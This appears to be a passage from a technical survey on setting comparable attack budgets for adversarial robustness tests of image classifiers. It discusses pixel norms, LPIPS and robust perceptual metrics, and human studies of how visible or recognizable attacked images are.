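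### Where pixel distances fail

Pixel norms are a poor measure of movement, as the one-pixel shift that Gilmer and colleagues mention shows. In a picture with a black left half and a white right half, the shift can turn one column of 224 pixels from white to black, which changes 672 color values by 255 levels each. The L∞ norm of this change is 255, the maximum possible, and the L2 norm is 255 × √672, or about 6,610. That is more than five times the L2 budget at which people called 12% of pairs different.

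Color shifts cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Brightening a whole photograph by 10 levels gives an L2 norm of 3,880, well above the budget of 2,400 at which people called half of the L2 pairs different, yet the photograph still looks ordinary, only slightly brighter. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the pixel distances of images from five attacks varied widely between kinds of attack. A pixel budget large enough to include every warp and color shift would also include very heavy noise.

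CIEDE2000, a standard color science formula for how different two colors look to people, offers a partial remedy. It corrects separately for lightness, hue and intensity of color. Averaged over the picture, it should be better than a plain norm for comparing recoloring with pixel noise, because equal steps in pixel values are not equal steps in perceived color. But it still compares each pixel with the one in the same place, so the shifted black and white picture would again get a large distance.

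### LPIPS

LPIPS compares what happens inside a neural network when each picture passes through it. A convolutional network processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, and at each position a list of numbers, one per channel, which respond to patterns such as edges or textures. A small shift or a change of shade alters many pixels but may leave these patterns largely in place. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate the distance as follows:

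1. Pass a picture through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, rescale the list of channel values so that its L2 norm is 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that large grids don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list, φ(x).
5. Do the same for the other picture, and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

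In symbols, with ĝ_l for the rescaled activations of layer l,

φ(x) = ( ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L) ) and d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Rescaling removes the overall strength of a layer's response at each position, so the distance depends only on the mix of patterns there. Suppose a layer has two channels, with values of 3 and 4 at some position in one picture. Rescaling turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. If the other picture has values of 6 and 8 there, they also become 0.6 and 0.8, and the position adds nothing to the distance. If it has 4 and 3, the rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.6, and the position adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the layer's sum of squares, before the division by grid size.

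Laidlaw and colleagues compute the distance from the outputs of five layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Because they take these outputs at points where the values can't be negative, two rescaled lists are at most √2 apart at any position. The distance therefore can't exceed √(5 × 2), or about 3.2. Their usual budget of 0.5 is about a sixth of that maximum.

Different papers use the name LPIPS for different formulas. The original version multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgments of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues omit the weights because the distance follows human vision well without them. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) includes the weights but prints the formula without the final square root. For the same unweighted activations, a distance of 0.5 with the square root is 0.25 without it. A paper that gives an LPIPS budget therefore also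 needs to state the network, the layers, any weights, and whether the formula takes the square root.

### How well does LPIPS track visibility?

To validate LPIPS on attacked images, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average distance for each attack and budget in their human study with its perceptibility. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet correlated strongly with perceptibility (r = 0.94). Those from a normally trained ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, correlated slightly less well. Even distances from a network with random weights correlated better than the L2 norm.

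The correlation is between 21 averages, one for each of seven attacks at three budgets, and each average pools many pairs. Averaging removes the differences between individual pictures, so the correlation doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a given pair. The budget also accounts for part of the correlation. Perceptibility rose with the budget for all seven attacks, so any distance that also rises with the budget will correlate with perceptibility to some extent. Calibration depends more narrowly on how much perceptibility varies between families at the same distance.

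The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the error from using LPIPS alone. The 21 perceptibility values have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. With r = 0.94, a straight-line prediction from LPIPS leaves √(1 − 0.94²), or 34%, of that spread, which is about 6.5 points. A tester who aims at 25% with LPIPS alone should therefore expect a typical family to land between about 18% and 32%. This is a tolerable error. It corresponds to about 12% in the L2 budget and 25% in the StAdv budget, judging by how fast perceptibility rose between the two tested budgets on either side of 25%. The medium ReColorAdv budget was about 50% above its matched value, so a tester using LPIPS would probably have caught that mismatch.

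### Attacks that combine families

A computed distance is especially useful for an attack that mixes families, since such an attack has two budgets in different units. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) built attacks from layers, such as pixel noise with an L∞ cap followed by a warp with a cap on displacement, and optimized all the layers together. They argue that the two kinds of change complement each other. Warps have a large effect near edges, where neighboring pixels differ, and almost none on flat backgrounds, where noise still works.

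They tested the combinations on a CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained against noise and warps together. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and the distances of the attacked images, with LPIPS multiplied by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100.

| Noise cap (levels) | Warp cap (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
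| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 22.0% | 3.45 | 2.57 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a warp of up to 0.4 pixels to the noise lowered accuracy by 13 points and also lowered both distances, even though the attacker had strictly more freedom. The distances depend on the changes the attacker actually makes, which the budget only limits. The search probably needed less noise once it could also bend edges. A tester who calibrates by distance should therefore measure the finished images and not assume that a larger budget means a larger distance.

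The distances also show that the pure attacks in the first two rows were badly matched. Noise of 8 levels and warps of 1.6 pixels are both common choices for CIFAR-10, but compared with the noisy images, the warped images were 77% further from their originals in LPIPS and twice as far in 1 − SSIM. Some of the 12-point difference in accuracy must come from this mismatch.

In another test, Jordan and colleagues had the attacker minimize LPIPS directly, with no cap on the noise or the warp. Every attack succeeded. Allowing a warp as well as noise reduced the average LPIPS distance by 32% and 1 − SSIM by 36%. SSIM was not part of the attacker's objective, so the drop in 1 − SSIM is some evidence that the images were more similar to the originals and the attacker had not just exploited a quirk of LPIPS. The experiment did not use human viewers to check this.

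### The unit depends on the network

Laidlaw and colleagues report that LPIPS distances calculated with AlexNet tend to be about twice those calculated with ResNet-50, so they use a budget of 0.5 with AlexNet and 0.25 with ResNet-50. But the ratio was only 1.3 on CIFAR-10, where images from their test attacks had an average distance of 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 they had trained adversarially.

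Halving the budget also doesn't make the attacks equally hard to withstand. The ImageNet-100 model kept only 4.2% or 2.4% accuracy at an AlexNet distance of 0.5. Against the same attack, it kept 39.6% or 53.8% when the distance was computed from its own activations and the budget was 0.25. This is plausibly because a change large enough to alter the model's output usually disturbs its internal activations too, so the attack uses up its budget quickly when those activations determine the distance.

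The classifier under test should not supply the distance, because the attack budget would then be in a different unit for each defense, and comparing defenses would be meaningless. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in their main results by measuring every attack with the same AlexNet.

### When the attacker optimizes against the distance

LPIPS can also serve as the budget itself, allowing any change that keeps the distance below ε. PPGD and LPA, the two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues added to their human study, work this way. Both are harder to build than a pixel attack because the boundary of the allowed set depends on a neural network.

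Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) follows the pattern of ordinary PGD. At each round it looks for the small change that most increases the classifier's loss for a given step in LPIPS. It approximates the network by its local slopes, collected in a matrix J, and solves

maximize ∇L · δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

where η is the step size. The exact solution requires inverting a huge matrix, so PPGD approximates it with five rounds of a standard iterative method.

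The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard boundary with a penalty during the search. It maximizes

L(f(x′), y) − λ × max(0, d(x′, x) − ε)

so an image inside the budget pays nothing, and an image outside pays in proportion to the excess. LPA starts with λ at 0.01. If the finished image lies outside the budget, it multiplies λ by 10 and runs the search again, up to a λ of 100. A final projection brings any remaining offender back inside.

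Both attacks have a budget in AlexNet LPIPS, so at equal budgets their images ought to be equally visible. In the human study they were not:

| LPIPS budget | PPGD pairs called different | LPA pairs called different |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |

At a budget of 0.5, people called LPA's pairs different three times as often as PPGD's. To reach 25% perceptibility, PPGD needs a budget of 1, while LPA needs about 0.45, estimated by the same interpolation as for the other attacks. These budgets differ by a factor of 2.2 even though they are in the same unit.

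One possible explanation is that PPGD often stopped short of its budget, so its images really were closer to the originals and the LPIPS distances were accurate. Another is that LPA, the more thorough search, may have found visible changes to which AlexNet responds weakly. The average distance each attack actually reached would distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the LPIPS budget is poor evidence of visibility for an attack that optimizes directly against LPIPS, because a search that is good at finding a classifier's blind spots can also find the metric's.

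### Invisible changes that produce large distances

A metric can also make the opposite error and assign a large distance to a change that nobody sees. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily an attacker can cause this. They used BAPPS, a collection of small image patches in which people saw a reference and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference. They kept the 12,227 cases in which all participants agreed, then attacked the chosen version by adding noise until the metric ranked it as farther from the reference than the other version.

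Their PGD attack changed each value by at most 3.8 levels out of 255. The percentages below cover only cases where the metric agreed with people before the attack.

| Metric | Ranking reversed by PGD | Ranking reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| L2 norm | 24% | 43% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

DISTS is a network-based metric designed to tolerate small differences in texture and position. It withstood PGD best but reversed its ranking in two thirds of cases after a change to a single pixel. No metric in the table resists both attacks. Ghildyal and Liu inspected images themselves and calculated the average pixel error to check that the changes were invisible. Their noise was about as large as the L∞ budget of 4 at which people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study called 11% of pairs different, so most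 of it, though not all, was probably hard to see.

An ordinary attack targets the classifier, not the metric, so these percentages overstate the danger for calibration. But noise made for one network often affects others. Ghildyal and Liu warped images to mislead LPIPS with AlexNet, then added 20 steps of PGD noise. The resulting images also reversed 43% of the rankings by LPIPS with VGG and 33% of those by DISTS. Noise made to mislead a classifier may likewise inflate LPIPS distances somewhat. If it inflates them more than warps or color shifts do, calibrating by LPIPS will set the pixel budgets too low relative to the others.

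### Metrics built to resist attack

*R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to the metric. At each step of learning the weights from BAPPS, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues attack one of the two distorted patches and train the metric to agree with people despite the attack. Averaged over the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS, agreement on clean patches was 69.2%, about the same as the 69.8% for plain LPIPS. With noise of up to 8/255 on one patch, agreement rose slightly, from 59.9% for plain LPIPS to 62.4%.

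Ghazanfari and colleagues also tested noise of up to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, optimized to maximize LPIPS. It pushed nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image above an LPIPS distance of 0.5, while the R-LPIPS distances stayed small. They describe noise of this size as nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, and people in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues already called 39% of pairs different at 8 levels. The large LPIPS distances therefore partly reflected changes people can see. The small R-LPIPS distances are also hard to interpret, because R-LPIPS uses a different scale from LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues go on to use 0.5 as the budget for new attacks bounded by R-LPIPS, which reduce the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defense from 9.8% to 0.2%. If R-LPIPS distances run smaller than LPIPS distances, the same budget permits a larger change, and the defense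 may have faced a stronger attack.

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) train a network to imitate DreamSim, a metric that combines three large vision models. The network's output can never move further than its input, measured in L2 distance, so adding a change δ to an image is guaranteed to shift its LipSim distance to any other image by at most ‖δ‖₂.

This guarantee is weak for calibration. LipSim distances run from 0 to 2, so with pixel values from 0 to 1, the guarantee rules out no distance once ‖δ‖₂ reaches 2. On a 224-pixel picture, changing every pixel value by 1.3 levels out of 255 is enough to reach that norm, and an L∞ budget of 4 levels allows a norm of 6.1. The guarantee also prevents only tiny changes from producing large distances, not visible changes from producing small ones, so a metric that returned zero for every pair of pictures would satisfy it.

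The strongest results so far are from Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They start from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions that turns each picture into a list of numbers, and use the angle between two lists as the distance between the pictures. They retrain the part of CLIP that processes pictures with one of two existing methods. FARE keeps the list for an attacked picture close to CLIP's original list for the clean one, and TeCoA trains the model to classify attacked pictures correctly. Both use L∞ changes of up to 4/255.

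The table shows how often each metric agreed with people's choices, before and after an L∞ attack of 4/255 on the reference picture. NIGHTS is a newer collection than BAPPS, with larger synthetic pictures that differ in features such as pose, color and the number of objects.

| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
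| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Retraining also improved CLIP on clean pictures, which is unusual because adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy somewhat. For R-LPIPS, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues had earlier measured 62.4% agreement on BAPPS under noise of 8/255, but Croce and colleagues measured only 7.0% under noise half as strong. The later attack ran for 100 steps and changed the reference picture, which affects its comparisons with both candidate pictures.

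Still, a calibration needs a metric with a fixed value at which changes become visible, and a metric can agree closely with people on NIGHTS without having one, because it only has to rank two versions of a picture correctly. On BAPPS, whose distortions are closer to those of attacks, even the best retrained model matched people's judgments in only about a quarter of the attacked cases. FARE also trains CLIP to ignore changes of up to 4/255, yet Redgrave and Czajka's practiced viewers spotted such changes more than half the time. A metric trained this way may underestimate pixel noise relative to warps, which it wasn't trained to ignore.

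Croce and colleagues write that a perceptual metric should ideally resist kinds of attack not used in its training, and they test this with an L2 budget of 3 as a proxy. L2 noise is similar to L∞ noise, so the test provides little evidence about warps, recoloring or fog. Plain LPIPS is easy to fool, but the evidence for it is more relevant to calibration because Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with human answers on pixel, spatial, color and compression attacks. Computing R-LPIPS, LipSim or robust CLIP distances on the pairs Laidlaw and colleagues released would show which metric best predicts perceptibility across families.

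### Choosing a metric and checking it on people

If the table contains only attacks bounded by pixel norms, ε√d with a discount is enough for a first setting. If it includes other kinds of distortion, AlexNet LPIPS is a reasonable default, with a robust metric as a cross-check. The metric's network should not be one of the classifiers under test, and no attack in the table should optimize against the metric. The metric should also not be one that a defense used to limit the distortion of its training images, because the calibration may then keep every attack near the region that defense trained on, and so favor it.

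With the metric fixed, the calibration could run like this:

1. Generate images for each attack at five or six budgets, each double the last, on the same few hundred originals.
2. Record the distance each finished image reaches, including images that failed to fool the classifier.
3. Choose a target distance within the range of every attack, and interpolate each attack's budget on a logarithmic scale.
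4. Generate new images at the interpolated budgets and show about 150 pairs per attack to people, with one judgment per pair and some identical pairs mixed in.
5. Compare the attacks' perceptibility against a tolerance chosen in advance.

With 150 independent judgments per attack, a perceptibility of 25% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, and the difference between two attacks has a margin of about 10. A tester could therefore detect a mismatch such as 11% against 42%, but not 11% against 17%. Testing five attacks takes 750 judgments, about a twentieth of the number that Laidlaw and colleagues collected. The tester would need four times as many to halve the margins.

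If one attack falls outside the tolerance, the metric is probably inaccurate for that family, and changing the target distance won't help. The tester should set that attack's budget from human answers at two or three further values and keep using the computed distance for the other attacks. A paper that does this should report both budgets for the corrected attack so readers can see how far off the metric was.

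## Setting the largest budget at which people still recognize the image

Matching attacks by visibility only works while visibility still varies with the budget. Artificial fog thick enough to cause classifier errors is obvious, so people would call nearly every pair of images different at every budget of interest. The same goes for heavy snow, overlaid stripes, or bars that hide parts of the picture. A tester could thin the fog until people noticed it in only 25% of pairs, but that would only test the classifier on faint haze.

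For plainly visible attacks, the tester can check whether people still give the image its original label. The recognizability limit is the largest budget at which they do.

### From people's labels to a limit

The experiment shows people one picture at a time and has them name what is in it:

1. Generate attacked pictures at five or six budgets per attack, each double the last.
2. Show each person only one version of any photograph, either clean or attacked at one budget. Someone who has already seen the clean version may recognize the foggy one from memory.
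3. Have people choose from a fixed list of labels that includes "can't tell".
4. Plot the share of correct labels, A(ε), against the budget, with clean pictures as the starting point A(0).
5. Set the limit at the budget ε* where accuracy has fallen by a proportion q, chosen in advance:

A(ε*) = (1 − q) × A(0)

Suppose people correctly label 95% of clean pictures, 92% with fog at a budget of 1,024, and 85% at 2,048. If q is 5%, the target is 0.95 × 95% = 90.25%, which is a quarter of the way down from 92% to 85%. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives a limit of 1,024 × 2^0.25, or about 1,220.

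Measuring a small drop in accuracy takes many answers. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, then with 150 independent answers at each budget, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, which is larger than the drop itself. With 500 answers at each budget, the margin is about 3 points. By comparison, 150 pairs per attack are enough for a rough check of visibility.

### Limits for frost, blur and compression

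Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured limits of this kind for eight kinds of random distortion, none of them optimized against a classifier. They wanted a testable requirement for vision software in products such as self-driving cars: if a change doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the software's.

About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with a noise pattern between pictures, and chose between "car" and "not car". For each distortion, the team sampled 1,000 pairs of original and distorted ImageNet pictures and had five people judge each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

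Hu and colleagues set the budget using a computed measure of visual change, Δv, rather than the distortion's own parameter, because the same setting affects different photographs differently. Brightening can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but wash it out in a pale one. Δv is 1 minus a picture quality score called VIF, which is 1 when a picture is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it degrades. They set Δv to 0 when VIF indicates that the picture has improved, or when a second metric indicates that the change is invisible.

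They then grouped the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. A second limit marks where people's answers stop matching the answers given for the originals, whether or not those answers were correct.

| Distortion | ImageNet, correct answers | ImageNet, same answers | CIFAR-10, correct answers | CIFAR-10, same answers |
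|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB values | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

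(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of the 0.87 in its table.)

The limits run from 0.48 for color jitter to 0.98 for blur. They would be about equal within each column if VIF tracked recognizability equally well for every distortion. At a Δv of 0.8, people still recognize blurred cars about as well as clean ones but are less accurate on cars with jittered colors. A computed distance therefore can't replace the human test here, though it can still order the pictures within one distortion family.

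The limits also don't carry over from one collection of pictures to another. JPEG compression has a limit of 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are far smaller and already look blurry. Within ImageNet, Hu and colleagues found that random subsets of 60% of the pictures gave much the same curves, so a tester can reuse a limit on new photographs from the same source.

The two definitions of the limit give very different results for contrast on ImageNet, 0.77 and 0.28. People may change their answers in both directions, so new errors and new correct answers cancel out in the average. Noise may also contribute, because the baseline for "same answers" comes from only about 50 pairs, the 5% with the smallest change. Correct answers are the better basis for calibration because testers score classifiers against the true label.

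The method's weak point is its significance test, which makes the limit depend on the size of the study. Suppose each group of pairs has 250 independent answers and people are right 95% of the time on the originals. A drop is then significant at about 2.3 points. With four times as many answers, that threshold falls to about 1.1 points, which lowers the limit even though human vision hasn't changed. If the limit is instead set by a stated loss, such as q = 5%, more answers make it more precise without shifting it systematically.

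### Checking standard severities against people

Many papers test classifiers on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two collections of randomly corrupted pictures at five preset severities. Hu and colleagues compared these severities with their own limits for what people tolerate. They found that ImageNet-C's top severity is above the limit for brightness but below it for Gaussian noise, blur and frost. CIFAR-10-C's top severity is above the limit for brightness and frost but below it for contrast and JPEG compression.

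Testing over the whole range of distortion up to the human limit can change which classifier looks best. Under the JPEG compression in CIFAR-10-C, the classifiers listed as RLAT and Gauss50percent came first and third of seven, with 99.1% and 99.0% accuracy. Over the whole range, RLAT scored 94.4% and Gauss50percent 97.0%. In a ranking by how little accuracy each classifier lost relative to clean images, Gauss50percent came first and RLAT fifth. All these scores are high because the classifiers only had to tell cars from everything else.

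None of the 13 classifiers in the study kept its clean accuracy over the full human range with 95% confidence, though several ImageNet models came close. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these models on such a wide range of distortion.

### Viewing time

Given ten seconds, people can often recognize a foggy picture that they would miss in a fifth of a second, so longer viewing raises the limit. Hu and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with machines fair. They also measured accuracy on the undistorted images at 200 milliseconds, because annotators had assigned the dataset's labels without a time limit. Using those labels as the baseline would have attributed errors caused by haste to the distortion.

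If the limit is meant to mark the point where an attacked image no longer has a correct label, people should be able to look at each image for as long as they want. A short exposure is better when the classifier replaces someone who has only a glance, such as a driver.

### Number of classes, and classes that people don't know

With only two answers to choose from, someone who sees nothing is still right half the time. The false-alarm correction from same-or-different experiments also works here if the share of correct answers expected from pure guessing replaces the false-alarm rate. After correction, a fall from 97% to 92% in a two-choice test means recognition dropped from 94% to 84%. With ten choices, the same fall means a drop from about 97% to 91%. A tester who allows the same 5-point loss in both experiments will allow almost twice as much damage in the two-choice one.

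The number of classes also changes what people need to see. Fog can hide the features that separate a chow chow from other breeds but leave a shape that is still obviously a dog. The limit for "dog" is then higher than for "chow chow", but it applies only if the tester also scores the classifier's answers as "dog" or "not dog". A budget based on the limit from a car test would be too large for many of the classes in a thousand-class classifier.

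Fine-grained classes cause another problem, because most people can't name many dog breeds even in clean pictures. Suppose annotators know the right label for only 60% of the clean pictures. An attack can only reduce accuracy on that 60%, so an overall loss of 5 points means they no longer recognize about 8% of the pictures they knew. For annotators who start at 95%, the same loss is about 5% of the pictures they knew. Setting q as a proportion of clean accuracy corrects for this, as long as the attack damages familiar and unfamiliar classes about equally.

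The tester can reduce annotators' labeling errors at the start by showing sample photographs of each class, letting annotators look up names they don't know, or merging breeds into broader classes for people and classifiers alike. This is safer than dropping every photograph that annotators mislabel when clean. Annotators will have guessed some of the remaining labels correctly, and they won't be as lucky on the attacked versions, which makes the attack look more damaging than it is.

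### A standard pixel budget that changes labels

Pixel attacks are supposed to stay far below the budget at which people stop recognizing the image. Sharif and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attack designed to mislead people can do so within an L∞ budget of 25 levels. Even an ordinary attack that isn't designed to mislead people can do so at 8 levels, the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained a model that kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This was the best result at the time, but their projections suggested that even unlimited computing power would get such models only to about 90%. To find out why, they examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures that the model had misclassified. Three members of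 the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labeled each picture and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then labeled the clean versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 90.46% on all 10,000 attacked pictures. They assumed that people would get 7,371 of the pictures right because the model had, and the three people correctly labeled about 64% of the other 2,629 on average.

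This leaves about 9.5 points of human error, but the attack did not cause all of it. The paper reports that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. The three people therefore got about 89% of the clean versions right if that means 25 percentage points, or about 85% if it means a quarter of the clean accuracy. They mislabeled about 300 to 400 of these pictures without any attack, which accounts for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points. The attack caused the remaining 6 or so points, which puts a budget of 8/255 slightly past the limit if q is 5% and well within it if q is 10%.

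This estimate is very uncertain. It relies on three researchers who knew what they were testing, which the paper acknowledges is a small and unusual sample. They labeled the clean pictures after practicing on the attacked ones, which may exaggerate the effect of the attack. On the other hand, people would surely mislabel a few of the 7,371 pictures that nobody was shown.

### Removing pictures that have lost their label

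Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing pictures from the test if their original label no longer fits after the attack. They count an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters, GPT-4 included, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures are invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model, so the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, while the rest show nothing clear.

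The rule is biased towards calling pictures valid. If none of the four raters can tell whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and each guesses, at least two will be right 69% of the time.

Removing the 727 pictures raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. But this is a poor way to compare defenses, because the team looked for invalid pictures only among those its own model had misclassified, so removing them could only raise that model's score. An attack on another defense may invalidate the labels of different pictures. It would be fairer to draw a random sample of attacked pictures for each defense, whether or not they fooled it, and have people label them all.

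Whether the 8/255 result applies to other settings depends on the size of the pictures and on the model under attack. Kang and colleagues show one picture that a person can still classify after changes of up to 32 levels. This is only one example, but it fits with the low JPEG and frost limits that Hu and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on the effect of the model. One found that attacks on a robust network fool people more easily. In the other, attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when the viewers had little time to look. A limit measured against an undefended model may therefore be too high for hardened ones, so it is safer to measure it with pictures made to attack the most robust model available.

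### Three strengths for nineteen attacks

Kang and colleagues put out a heavily revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023, with Maximilian Kaufmann as the new first author. It has nineteen attacks outside the pixel norms, eighteen of them new, and tests models on the full ImageNet collection. Eight of the attacks form the core of the benchmark. Besides Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor, these are:

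- Wood, which lays rings like those of a tree trunk over the picture;
- Glitch, which grays the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colors within each bar;
- Kaleidoscope, which covers the picture with colored polygons;
- Pixel, which averages the color within blocks so that the picture looks coarse.

Each attack has a low, medium and high strength. The paper lists the values but gives no rule for choosing them, whereas the 2019 version had a rule for its largest budget. From medium to high, the budget doubles for JPEG, Elastic, Wood and Pixel, but grows only 1.4 times for Glitch and 1.5 times for Gabor and Kaleidoscope. The budgets can't be compared directly with those from 2019 because the attacks now limit different quantities. For example, Elastic's budgets ranged from 0.25 to 16 in 2019 and now range from 0.1 to 0.5.

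The revised paper includes a human check of the medium strengths. Four paid raters per picture either chose a class from a list or answered that the picture was too corrupted, and the majority answer counted. They spent about four seconds on each picture. The last column below is 100% minus the other two, and should be the share of pictures that got a wrong label.

| Attack | Low, medium, high budget | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
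|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Gabor | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 93.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| JPEG | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 93.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Pixel | 3, 5, 10 | 92.6% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Elastic | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Wood | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 91.4% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Snow | 10, 15, 25 | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
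| Glitch | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

Kang and colleagues report that people's accuracy on the attacked pictures averages 91.2%, though the eight rows average 90.8%. They conclude that the attacks preserve the content of the pictures and that models have room to improve. This seems right for seven of the eight attacks. Medium Glitch lowers people's accuracy by 15 points, so it exceeds the limit at any q up to 15%. If q is 5%, the target is 90.6%, and Snow narrowly misses it too.

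The Glitch result depends on how the tester counts "too corrupted" answers. Raters rarely mistook a glitched picture for something else. They mostly declined to label it, so Glitch did less damage than Snow or Wood if only wrong labels count. For calibration, a refusal should count as a failure, because the classifier has to return the original label and people couldn't find it. Raters were also told that one of the labels was in the picture and that they should avoid the "corrupted" answer unless necessary, which pushes unsure people to guess.

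Majority voting makes pictures look more recognizable than they are to one person. If four raters are each right 80% of the time, independently, and no two ever give the same wrong label, the correct label gets the most votes on 97% of the pictures. A limit meant to describe a single viewer should be based on individual answers.

The check covers one strength per attack, so it can't show the largest budget at which people still recognize the image. It supports the medium budgets of most core attacks but doesn't show whether people can still label the high-strength images. It also excludes Fog and the other ten extra attacks.

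Defenses get a score called UA2, which is the plain average of a model's accuracy on the eight core attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) × Σ Acc(A, ε_A)

Kang and colleagues use the medium budgets for their main results. The best model reached 27.7%, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The formula doesn't adjust for how hard each attack is, so the choice of budget ε_A directly affects the score. Glitch counts as much as JPEG, even though people would lose about 20 points on it.

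### Equally recognizable attacks can differ in difficulty

At medium strength, people recognized JPEG and Kaleidoscope pictures about equally well, labeling 93.4% and 93.0% of them correctly, but classifiers' accuracy differed widely between the two attacks. Kang and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-base model, a modern convolutional network, adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255. It scored 39.0% against JPEG and 2.5% against Kaleidoscope. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a larger network of the same type without adversarial training, scored 0.0% against JPEG and 24.3% against Kaleidoscope.

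The human data therefore don't show whether JPEG or Kaleidoscope is harder for a model, and the answer varies between models. The L∞-trained model probably withstands JPEG better because small changes to frequency coefficients resemble the pixel noise it was trained on. Raising each attack to its own recognizability limit wouldn't remove such differences, because those limits don't depend on how difficult an attack is for a network. Finding out how much accuracy is attainable against Kaleidoscope requires training a model on Kaleidoscope itself.

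## Measuring attack strength with models trained against each attack

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang and colleagues train several models on each attack and call the best accuracy that any of them reaches against it Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA). For an attack A with a budget of ε,

ATA(A, ε) = max over ε′ of Acc(A, ε, M(A, ε′))

where M(A, ε′) is a model adversarially trained on A with a budget of ε′, and Acc is that model's accuracy when the attacker has a budget of ε. A high ATA means that a model can learn to withstand the attack. The architecture stays fixed, with ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100 and the smaller ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10.

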